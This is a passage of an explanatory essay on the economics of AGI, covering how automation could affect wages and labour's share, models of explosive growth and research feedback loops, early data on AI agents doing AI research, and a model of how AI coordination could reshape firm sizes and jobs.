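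Real workers also start with tools, so wages could fall below today's level even if both proofs are correct. Korinek and Suh also assume that machines are equally good at every task they can do, which removes the gain workers got in the earlier example from specialising in hands-on work, where AI needed more compute.

Other assumptions can reverse the results in either direction. If the business-as-usual scenario includes a fixed resource such as minerals, with a 10% share of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25. Faster technological progress, however, raises wages even after full automation. Society could also keep labour scarce by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Slowing automation would help workers too, but society would give up a growing fraction of output.

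### A smaller share of a larger total

The average wage is labour's share of income multiplied by output per hour of work, so wages could double in the earlier two-task economy while labour's share halved.

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that gives workers the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Automation that reduces labour's share raises the average wage if the share is above this level, but lowers the wage if the share is already below it.

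They estimate that labour's share is above the wage-maximising level in the US and the eleven other industrial countries they studied. In the US, a 1% fall in the share (from 60% to 59.4%, for example) goes with a 2.4% rise in wages. They attribute about 16% of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share.

The theorem is more convincing than the estimates. The fitted equations explain less than a quarter of the variation in the data. The estimated effect also depends on the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars changes the answer unless the other fitted numbers compensate. And the US labour share fell by only about 0.1% a year over the period, which is weak evidence of what would happen if it fell towards zero.

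The effect on wages also depends on why labor's share falls. Autor and Kausik assume that innovation or investment causes the fall. If companies instead take a larger share by using market power, output doesn't rise to make up for it, and wages fall.

### Who pays for the machines?

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, but workers' savings fund part of it, and those savings shrink if automation cuts workers' income. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation can pay for itself. They call AI that does human jobs "artificial labour", because it works like a person but its owners can buy more of it, as they can with machines. "Breakaway" happens when savings from the income of capital and artificial labour cover all the investment needed to maintain and extend automation.

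Suppose output is 100, of which capital earns 40, artificial labour 20 and workers 40. The owners of capital and artificial labour save a quarter of their income, workers save a tenth, and automation needs 17 of investment. The owners save only 15, so automation also needs some of the 4 that workers save. If further automation moved 10 of income from workers to artificial labour, the owners would save 17.5 and could fund automation alone. They could do so even if that automation reduced output to 98, because with the same 70% share of output they would still save just over 17.

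Breakaway doesn't have to hurt workers. If the share of tasks done by machines stays constant, more artificial labour raises workers' total income when the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is below 1 divided by capital's share of income. For a capital share of 0.4, the threshold is 2.5, and workers lose above it. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) also finds that wages rise unless AI can replace labour much more easily than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates come from machines that couldn't do most jobs, so they are a poor guide to AGI.

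Edhan and Hellman also study what happens as machines take over nearly all tasks. A job survives as long as at least one of its core tasks still needs a person. If every job has ten core tasks and machines take over tasks at random, 65% of jobs survive when machines do 90% of tasks, about 10% at 99%, and 1% at 99.9%. Total labour income can fall at the same rate as the number of jobs, or more slowly, so average income per surviving job can hold steady or rise. But if total labour income disappears while the number of people offering their labour stays the same, the wage falls to zero.

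That can't happen in the other two models, where a displaced worker can always do a task that machines also do and earn what the machine would. In Edhan and Hellman's model, human labour contributes nothing to a task once machines have taken it over. Workers can make up for the tasks they lose only if AI makes them productive enough in the remaining tasks or the other inputs grow enough.

### Comparative advantage when AI is better at everything

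*What will remain for people to do* gives three reasons why work could survive AGI: comparative advantage, a preference for human service, and tasks that call for human moral judgement. Comparative advantage means being better at one thing relative to the other things you could do. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. He still hires the secretary because typing would take time away from much more valuable deals.

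The venture capitalist can't copy himself, but AI companies can run more copies of a model whenever they have the chips and power. Noahpinion therefore argues that people keep good jobs on the condition that something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people, as a shortage of compute would.

Restrepo's model includes such a limit, since compute is always finite, and people specialise in the work where they save the most compute. But this doesn't keep their wages rising, because a large enough machine economy expands into that work too and sets its price. People are then in the position of a small country trading with a huge one that makes both goods.

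Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage high enough to live on. Suppose a day's work earns $20, but demand from data centres has raised the price of land and energy so much that a day's food costs $30. The worker would go hungry despite having a comparative advantage. Noahpinion describes this as the real economic danger and favours laws that stop AI from using too much land and energy. The same problem undermines Restrepo's AGI-free zone and Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, so competition for fixed resources is the most important threat to wages in these models.

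A practical objection comes from the podcaster Patel, who points out in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* that companies may design production around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. A person in such a process could slow it down or introduce errors. If that costs more than the person's work is worth, nobody will hire them, even for the task they do relatively best.

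### Paying for a human

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI as good as the world's best therapists were available at any hour. If customers did insist on humans, whatever the price difference, and kept wanting more such services as they got richer, human work would be a permanent bottleneck. Wages could then rise with output, and labour's share might not fall to zero.

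The economist Alex Imas, who works at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks a large part of the economy could work this way. *What will be scarce?* calls this part the relational sector, meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. It includes nurses, teachers and therapists as well as artists. A doctor might leave all the paperwork and diagnosis to AI and still have a job, because patients want to hear the result from a person.

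Farming offers a precedent. It employed about 40% of US workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now, because people can only eat so much and spent their extra income on other things. Imas cites research that attributes over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes, and less than a quarter to changes in relative prices. If AI makes people rich and they want more services from humans as they get richer, their spending will shift to those services even though machines make everything else cheap.

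Imas also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44% more if it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print only 21% more. This suggests that people see AI work as easy to reproduce. Art is a favourable case for human work, though, because buyers have always cared who made it, so the experiment can't show what people would pay for human work in other fields, such as accounting.

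Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Philip Trammell, shows that even a weak preference for human services could lead people to spend most of their money on them. In his example, machine-made goods can give a person at most 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1. The supply of human services stays at 1 unit per person. As the supply of machine-made goods grows from 1 unit per person to 5 and then 10, the share of spending that goes to human services rises from 9% to 52% and then 99%. The share rises because people have so many goods that one more is worth almost nothing to them, while a human service such as a concert is as enjoyable as before.

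Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to approach zero, mainly because machines will also invent new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything else on singers, but people went on to invent cars and smartphones. In Trammell's example, new products raise the limit of 10, and people need proportionally more goods to get close to it. If the limit rises to 100 while goods per person rise from 1 unit to 10, the share spent on human services falls from 9% to about 1%, instead of rising to 99% as it would if the limit stayed at 10.

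Human services also take time to enjoy, so someone with far better machine-made entertainment might skip a human performance even if it were free, just as many people prefer a film to a play. Other things, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts, will also stay scarce, and people could spend the same money on those instead.

Imas and Trammell cite the same study by the economist Joachim Hubmer to support opposite conclusions. Hubmer found that richer US households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, as Imas would expect. But labour's share of national income fell because companies kept finding new uses for capital. This supports Trammell on the overall share, though it doesn't rule out a large relational sector. Imas accepts that labour's share may shrink and claims only that it will stay substantial.

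Labour's share could also depend on who saves. Some people never tire of owning more, and they tend to save more than those who spend their money on human services. They could come to own most of the wealth, and if they spend it on more machines, labour's share will fall whatever everyone else prefers. Imas told Patel that rich people have usually spent their fortunes in the end, often to win admiration, and that returns on capital would fall if most people had all the goods they wanted. Trammell thinks the great fortunes of the past broke up because heirs squandered them or foundations gave them away, which might not happen if the owners lived much longer. Imas had no answer to the possibility of a few people who keep accumulating wealth dominating the economy.

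Both economists say either outcome is possible. Imas wants surveys that measure how much extra people would pay to keep a human in each part of a service, but surveys can't measure this for products that don't exist yet. Even if Trammell is right, workers could still earn good wages from a small share of a very large economy. If labour's share fell from 60% to 6% while output per worker grew twentyfold, the average wage would double. But a few star performers could earn most of that 6%, leaving the typical worker no better off.

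## Would AGI make economic growth explode?

Output per worker takes about 150 years to grow twentyfold at 2% a year, but only about 11 years at 30% a year. Whether people could live well on a small share of income therefore depends on how fast an AGI economy would grow. "Explosive" growth commonly means growth of around 30% a year, the high threshold mentioned earlier, but it can also mean growth that keeps accelerating.

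Trammell and Korinek distinguish two versions of that acceleration, using definitions from Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite on every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date. Infinite output is physically impossible, so the economy could realistically follow such a path only until it ran short of land or energy.

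### Machines that build machines

Investment normally has diminishing returns. If capital earns a third of all income, doubling the number of machines raises output by only about 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26), because there are no extra workers to use them. AGI would remove this limit. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles output, and growth depends on how quickly machines pay for more machines:

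Growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) starts its simulations with an economy that invests 20% of output, has 2.5 units of capital per unit of output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. These numbers give a growth rate of 0.20 ÷ 2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. Such an economy could grow forever without any more workers, but it wouldn't grow unusually fast.

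Growth would reach 15% if the economy invested half its output, or 27% if each machine produced four times as much. If technology kept improving the machines, the growth rate would keep rising, which is a Type I explosion. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth across the models they review, even if machines did no research. Based on the arithmetic above, this requires machines that are cheap compared with what they produce, or that keep getting better.

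### Research that speeds up research

Machines could also discover how to make better machines. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* complains that economists have been slow to take it seriously. Their standard tool for studying it is an equation for new ideas:

New ideas per year = q × R^λ × A^φ

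R is research input, such as scientists and laboratories, and A is the stock of ideas. The constant q sets the overall pace. If λ is below one, doubling the research input less than doubles the number of new ideas, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work. A positive φ means old ideas help researchers find new ones, while a negative one means researchers have already found the easy ideas.

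Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, q × R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ). Jones and Tonetti use λ = 1 and φ = −2, based on earlier research into how quickly ideas have become harder to find. The growth rate is then qR ÷ A³, so when the stock of ideas doubles, keeping the same growth rate takes eight times as much research.

In this model, called semi-endogenous growth, growth comes from research but lasts only while research input keeps growing. With these numbers, the stock of ideas grows a third as fast as research input in the long run (λ ÷ (1 − φ) = 1/3). A one-time tenfold increase in researchers would speed up growth at first, but the stock of ideas would end up only about 2.2 times as large as otherwise (the cube root of ten). The 2030 scenarios by Korinek and colleagues use this kind of equation, which is one reason AI adds so little through research in them.

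AI changes the result if research input can grow along with the ideas it produces. Suppose that machines do all the research but people still do some of the work of producing goods. Better ideas raise output, and the economy invests part of the extra output in more research machines. If A is total factor productivity and α is capital's share of income, a 1% increase in A eventually raises the number of machines by 1 ÷ (1 − α)%. To keep ideas growing at the same rate, the number of machines has to rise by (1 − φ)% when λ is one. The condition for explosive growth in Aghion and colleagues' model then becomes:

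1 ÷ (1 − α) > 1 − φ

With α at one-third and φ at −2, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 3. The stock of machines grows only half as fast as research requires, and the acceleration dies out. At this value of φ, the condition holds once α exceeds two-thirds. Explosive growth therefore requires machines to do much of the work outside the laboratory too, unless ideas are easier to find than a φ of −2 implies. If machines do all the work of producing goods as well, α equals one and growth explodes for any value of φ. This is why Trammell and Korinek say that automating research would speed up the transformation but might not be enough on its own.

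### When several feedback loops combine

An economy-wide average may hide fields where research is much more productive. Software is the obvious candidate, because developers can copy a better algorithm onto every existing chip. If AI did all software research on a fixed number of chips, research input would rise in proportion to software efficiency. Progress would then accelerate if λ ÷ (1 − φ), measured for software alone, were above one, meaning that each doubling of research input more than doubled efficiency in the long run.

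*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea equation to a network of fields. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth is explosive if these feedbacks together outweigh the diminishing returns to research.

An example with made-up numbers shows why the network matters. Suppose a 10% improvement in software leads to a further 6% improvement in software and 5% in chips, and a 10% improvement in chips leads to a further 6% in chips and 5% in software. Without the link to chips, software would improve by 10%, then 6%, then 3.6%, and the gains would keep shrinking. With the link, if both fields start with a 10% improvement, each improves by 11% in the next round and 12.1% in the one after, so progress accelerates even though neither field could sustain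 it alone.

Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In their simulation, which they fit to trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent infinite output if automation advances fast enough.

The result is much more dramatic than in the one-sector example, mainly because software has its own rate of diminishing returns. Nobody knows that rate well. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, which uses mathematics from two of the same economists, gives the software loop only about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for the production of more chips. These percentages are judgements, and the two likelier loops also involve factories, which take longer to build than software takes to copy.

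### How bottlenecks limit the gain

Jones and Tonetti think growth will accelerate, but slowly. In their model every task is essential, so the economy depends on its bottlenecks, which they call "weak links". They ask what would happen if some tasks suddenly cost nothing and machines did unlimited amounts of them.

Let s be the share of spending that goes to those tasks today and ε the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If people and machines on the other tasks carry on as before, output can rise at most to:

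(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(ε ÷ (1 − ε)) times its old level

At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is one and the limit is 1 ÷ (1 − s). This limit also applied in the two-task economy, where desk work received half of all income, so unlimited desk work could only double output.

| Share of spending on tasks that become unlimited | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software's share of US GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
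| 10% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.37 |
| 33% (Jones and Tonetti's figure for cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. At that value, doing all of today's cognitive work for free would raise output by less than a fifth. They base this value on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, most of which find elasticities below one. An average across studies is 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between capital and labour, because firms can also replace labour by automating more tasks.

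The history of computers offers some evidence that computing can't easily replace other inputs. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income paid to computers and other information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If substitution were easy, firms would probably have spent a growing share of their money on computing as it got cheaper.

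The limit assumes that nobody moves to the remaining tasks. Suppose labour is the only input, the elasticity is 0.5, and half of all workers do the tasks that become unlimited. Output would double if those workers did not move, and quadruple if they all switched to the other tasks and did them equally well. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so doubling is a better guide to the first few years and quadrupling to the long run.

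### Why the acceleration could take decades

The limit also assumes that machines do a fixed set of tasks, while in practice they keep taking on new ones. At an elasticity of 0.5, the table's maximum is 10 times today's output when people still do 10% of tasks, but 100 times when they do 1%. Growth therefore depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining human tasks.

Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the economy can grow at a steady rate forever. In one of their simulations, capital's share of income levels off at about a third even though people end up doing almost none of the tasks. Machine-made goods become so cheap that people spend most of their money on the few things that still need human work.

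Jones and Tonetti estimate that in US private business since 1950, machines have taken over about 1.7% of the tasks still done by workers each year. Workers then concentrate on fewer tasks, which adds about 2.4% a year to output per worker at an elasticity of 0.3 (1.7% ÷ 0.7). By the same formula, growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks every year, ten times the historical rate.

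They also calculate that better machines would have added little to growth if firms hadn't found new tasks for them. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

Jones and Tonetti add an equation for ideas to their model to project the future. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks and raise output, and higher output funds more research. They run the model twice, once with machines improving at the rate they have across private business and once with all machines improving as fast as they have in the computer industry.

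| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 percentage points a year | 9.5 percentage points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | Almost 10% in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Explosion after more than 75 years | Infinite income before 2060 |
| If 3% of tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% |

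In the private business case, income in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The last two rows also look the same for about 75 years in this case, so nobody could tell from growth statistics which of the two outcomes was coming.

Jones and Tonetti also study a middle case, in which the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. There, growth explodes if the following number is above one:

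λ ÷ (1 − φ) × [0.5 + θ × k ÷ (1 − k)]

The first part is the return to research from the idea equation, which is one-third here. A 1% increase in ideas raises people's productivity on a task by 0.5% and machines' productivity by θ%, where θ is 4.13 in the private business case and 9.96 in the computer case. Capital's long-run share of income, k, is about 0.36. The total is about 0.95 in the first case and 2.06 in the second.

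With a value of 0.95, growth settles at 19% a year, but only after far more than a century. With 0.90, it settles at 9%, and with anything above one, it explodes. Small errors in the inputs can therefore drastically change the long-run result.

One especially uncertain input is the rate of past automation. Jones and Tonetti measured it by having ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. If the true rate was half the tool's estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

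The March 2026 draft also warns that its numbers may change. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026) puts growth in the fastest scenario at 13% by 2040 instead of almost 10%. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because machines could take over the remaining tasks much sooner than in the scenarios Jones and Tonetti consider. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously people take weak links.

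*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth speeds up only once machines can do the vast majority of tasks. For example, computers can invert matrices (a standard calculation) at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. This describes past computers well, but AGI would also make those decisions.

### Can there be bottlenecks after AGI?

Cunningham argues that models with modest growth implicitly assume AGI is decades away, because by his definition it hasn't arrived while any task still needs a person. He thinks the modelers should explain why they are so confident AGI is that far away.

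To show what would happen otherwise, he imagines 100 million AGIs, each able to do one person's work, whose number doubles every year. He treats this as a yearly doubling of the US labour force and says GDP would rise by a third each year. That figure is too low, because with his two-thirds labour share, doubling labour multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. GDP would rise by 59%, even before anyone builds more equipment.

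Cunningham also says that growth would soon approach 100% a year as capital catches up. With the 20% investment rate and other starting values from Jones and Tonetti, growth would reach about 80% after five years.

His example overstates growth in the first few years, because people are still a large part of the workforce. The US has about 170 million workers, so when the number of AGIs doubles from 100 million to 200 million, total labour rises from 270 million to 370 million, or by 37%, and output rises by about 23%. After several more doublings, people are such a small share of total labour that it nearly doubles every year.

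Research would speed up too. If research labour grew 100% a year instead of 5%, Cunningham expects productivity to grow 20 times as fast. Under the idea equation with φ = −2, ideas would eventually grow 26% a year instead of 1.6%, about 16 times as fast.

He also argues that growth could be explosive even if AGI spreads slowly. Suppose the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year, so that half of any gap remains after 20 years. If potential output doubles every year, it is 32 times its starting level after five years. Closing 3.5% of a gap that large adds more than the whole of the original economy in one year. The argument holds only if potential output grows that fast.

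The argument is weakest on equipment. Cunningham's production function has an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and capital, so more labour always raises output substantially. With 32 times as much labour and no new capital, output would rise tenfold. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would rise only 2.8-fold, and could never more than triple however much labour was added, because the AGIs would run out of laboratories, vehicles and robot bodies. They could build more, but growth in the first few years would depend heavily on how quickly they could do so.

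Cunningham accepts that natural resources are a longer-lasting limit. If land, energy and minerals account for 10% of spending and their supply is fixed, making everything else unlimited could raise output at most tenfold, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Growth could still be explosive before resource limits ended it. A tenfold rise over ten years means growth of 26% a year, while at 2% a year the same rise would take 116 years.

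Cunningham is right that human bottlenecks disappear under his definition of AGI. But this doesn't refute Jones and Tonetti, whose model also produces explosive growth once machines can do everything. Cunningham disagrees with them about how long some tasks will still need humans, which can't be inferred from past automation or from a definition of AGI.

### A model with the whole loop

In most of these models, the modeller chooses how quickly AI improves or derives it from ideas in general. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, instead derives it from spending on AI. Its model, *GATE* (2025), has three modules:

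- The AI development module turns spending on chips, data centres and research into "effective compute", which is the amount of processing power adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. Twice as many chips and algorithms that are twice as efficient give four times the effective compute.
- The automation module turns effective compute into work. Using more of it to train AI widens the range of tasks that AI can do. Using more of it to run AI provides more digital workers for those tasks.
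- The economic module combines this work with human labour, capital and a fixed resource such as land. The economy consumes some of the resulting output and invests the rest, partly in AI, which starts the loop again.

The loop slows down because expanding chip production too quickly raises costs, energy is limited, and tasks that AI can't do yet become bottlenecks. Users can change the strength of these constraints in an online version. They can also choose between two extremes, in which displaced workers either all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force for good.

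GATE's main result is that investment and automation reinforce each other and can make growth accelerate. The size of the acceleration depends on the model's settings, so GATE has no single prediction for growth. Korinek and colleagues use it as a point of comparison for their extreme scenario but not for the two milder ones.

The baseline version probably overestimates AI investment. It assumes a planner who knows exactly what AI will be able to do and sets investment to maximise people's consumption over time. Real investors don't know whether more compute will pay off, and competitors can copy much of what their research discovers. Two optional settings add these problems, and both reduce investment. The model still has no competing companies, and a race between them could push investment above what a planner would choose.

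Epoch AI lists other simplifications in GATE. The model leaves out the supply and quality of training data, and it measures all algorithmic progress on a single scale. It uses a fixed set of tasks and doesn't distinguish physical work from cognitive work, so more compute makes it possible to automate plumbing in the same way as tax law. These choices could make automation in the model too fast. But the model also leaves out all productivity growth unrelated to AI, such as gains from other research in medicine or materials science, which makes its growth too slow.

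### Is the research loop already running?

AI companies now publish some evidence on how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

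The results vary widely by type of work, as the bottleneck models assume. Agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

The formula for bottlenecks gives a rough idea of how these numbers could affect the speed of research. Suppose AI could do 46% of all research work at unlimited speed, while people did the rest at their usual pace. With an elasticity of 0.5, research output would rise by at most 85%. That would be a big gain for a laboratory, but a one-off. For growth to explode, AI would have to keep taking over more of the work or keep getting better at it.

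The real figure could be lower, because 46% is the success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not a share of all research. OpenAI also warns that part of the increase may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). OpenAI reported more research activity, but TechRadar points out that this doesn't by itself show faster scientific progress.

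Research also needs new ideas, which have mostly come from people. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant, Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said a main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training still credited people with all the ideas they named. This evidence is anecdotal, but it concerns the kind of task that Jones expects to hold growth back.

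The software loop also depends on whether algorithms can keep improving without more chips. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a chip shortage could slow algorithmic progress even if AI did all the thinking. The economist Matt Clancy called experiments a bottleneck in a 2023 debate on explosive growth that Cunningham cites.

Compute is growing quickly. Cunningham chose 100 million AGIs for his example because the equivalent of roughly that many H100s, a widely used AI chip, is likely to exist in 2030. He cites Epoch AI's chip sales data for this figure and calls a doubling every year after that a conservative extrapolation of trends. This growth supports AI progress but makes the software loop harder to study, because algorithms have improved while researchers had increasing compute for experiments.

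To find out whether the software loop can sustain itself, economists would need to compare the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research input (staff, AI agents and compute for experiments). Suppose efficiency rises fourfold in a year, which is two doublings. If input only doubled, each doubling of input brought two doublings of efficiency, and fully automated software research would accelerate if that ratio held. If input grew eightfold, which is three doublings, each one brought only two-thirds of a doubling of efficiency, and the acceleration would fade. OpenAI's figures measure how much of the work AI can do, but they don't show which case is closer to the truth.

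## What changes when models include firms?

OpenAI's success rates measure how well AI agents do separate tasks, but most work happens in firms, where results also depend on how well people or agents work together. Most of the models so far leave this out. In a task-based model, it makes no difference how workers are grouped, so one firm of 200 workers produces as much as two firms of 100.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), by Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg at Google DeepMind, presents a model in which output depends partly on the size and make-up of firms. In this model, an AI that outperforms most individuals can still do worse than a well-matched team. AI could also transform an industry if its copies got better at working together, even without improving at any single task.

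### An economy of 14 people

Imas and colleagues distinguish competence, which is skill at tasks, from coordination, which is the ability to work with others. They illustrate the difference with 14 people:

| Role | Number | Coding skill | Writing skill | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

A firm's competence depends on its members' average skills:

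Competence = 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder alone has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, because poor writing holds the coder back. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5. In a firm of m workers, output is then:

Output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m ÷ (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(coordination − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the cost of keeping more people in step, which keeps rising if average coordination is below one. Output per worker peaks at this size:

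Best firm size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

At a coordination of 0.75, the best firm size is six. The twelve coders and writers produce 165 units in two firms of six, but only 159 in one firm of twelve. Competence doesn't appear in the formula for firm size, so more competent workers make a firm more productive without making it larger.

A coordinator working alone would earn 0.70. In a firm with three coders and three writers, a coordinator raises the best firm size to 7 and earns 2.41, while each coder and writer earns 4.15. A test of individual skills would rank coordinators last and fail to measure most of their value.

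### Adding AI

Firms can now run any number of AI copies at a cost of 1 each. The first AI has average human ability, with competence of 1.69 and coordination of 0.78. Each copy in an AI-only firm produces about 5 units, compared with 13 per person in the human teams. The human teams produce more per member because people have different strengths, while the copies all have the same ones.

AI still cuts the pay of specialists and coordinators, although nobody loses a job. The product had sold for 0.30 per unit because only 14 people could make it, but AI firms can sell it for 0.20. A specialist now earns 2.90 instead of 4.15, and a coordinator earns 1.30 instead of 2.41.

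These wages are measured against the cost of running an AI copy. In units of the product these workers make, specialists' pay rises from 13.8 to 14.4, while coordinators' pay falls from 8.0 to 6.4. Total pay rises from 182 to 185 units, which fits Restrepo's result that AGI doesn't reduce the workforce's total wages. Whether these workers become poorer therefore depends on whether AI also makes the other things they buy cheaper.

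Imas and colleagues then improve the AI's task skills, its coordination, or both. In their model, firms sell in a very large market and a small niche, and people won't work for less than 0.25.

| AI | Task skill | Coordination | Best size of an AI firm | Specialist wage | Coordinator wage | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Average human ability | 1.69 | 0.78 | 7 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
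| Better task skills | 12 | 0.78 | 7 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Better coordination | 1.69 | 1.60 | Unlimited | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 13 |
| Both | 12 | 1.05 | Unlimited | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

When AI has better task skills, coordinators earn more than specialists, because they make very productive copies of the AI work better together. But coordinators are the first to lose their jobs if AI coordinates better than people do. Specialists keep their jobs in the niche market because they accept low enough wages. This holds even in the last row of the table, but that row covers AI only slightly beyond the coordination threshold, and further improvement could change the result.

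### The coordination threshold

In the formula, firms have no best size once coordination passes one, because a bigger firm is always more productive. Doubling a large firm's workforce multiplies output per worker by about 2^(coordination − 1). At a coordination of 0.95, output per worker falls by 3.4%, so large firms do better to split up. At 1.05, it rises by 3.5%, so they do better to merge. The best size is 34 workers at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99.

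Imas and colleagues prove that if AI's coordination is below one, each firm's share of a market shrinks towards zero as the market grows very large. If it is above one, a single firm ends up with almost all the output. A small improvement in coordination can therefore reorganise an industry after large gains in task skills have left firm sizes unchanged. The change is less sharp in a small market because the giant firm would run out of customers.

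The giant firm also depends on some generous assumptions. In the model, AI copies are available in any quantity at a constant price, so chips never run short. The firm makes no profit because a rival could always offer to replace it, whereas a real firm might charge monopoly prices. The paper names regulation, capacity limits and competition between AI providers as likely obstacles.

Other researchers disagree about the direction of change. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that firms can't grow indefinitely because of human limits that AI may not share. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that large firms will break up, because shared protocols will let companies buy work from competing AI agents instead of organising it themselves. *Organizing Intelligence* covers only coordination inside firms, so it can't rule this out. If AI makes it cheaper both to deal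 with outsiders and to manage a large firm, the result depends on which cost falls further. Nobody has tested the prediction in *The Headless Firm* against data on firm sizes over time.

### Gradual and sudden job losses

Jobs can disappear suddenly even below the coordination threshold. Imas and colleagues show this by raising the lowest wage people will accept from 0.25 to 1, the cost of an AI copy.

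In one simulation, people and AI work in the same firm. As the AI's task skill rises from 3 to about 3.3, the firm gradually cuts its specialists from 4.6 to none (the model allows fractions of a worker). In another, people and AI work in separate firms, and AI's coordination improves while its task skill stays at 4. When coordination reaches about 0.85, AI firms become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

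The second result is abrupt partly because the human firms in the model are identical, so they all fail at the same point. Real firms have different costs and customers, so they would close at different times. The model also isn't tied to calendar time, so a "sudden" change could take a month or several years.

In a Substack note about the paper, Imas says AI will probably affect wages before employment or market structure. This prediction follows from a model in which wages adjust freely, but in the 2030 scenarios, rigid pay can turn wage cuts into job losses. Some of the evidence that Imas and colleagues cite also counts against the prediction. In occupations exposed to AI, studies find that junior employment has fallen by 7.7% to 19% and starting wages by 4.2%.

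### Testing the coordination model

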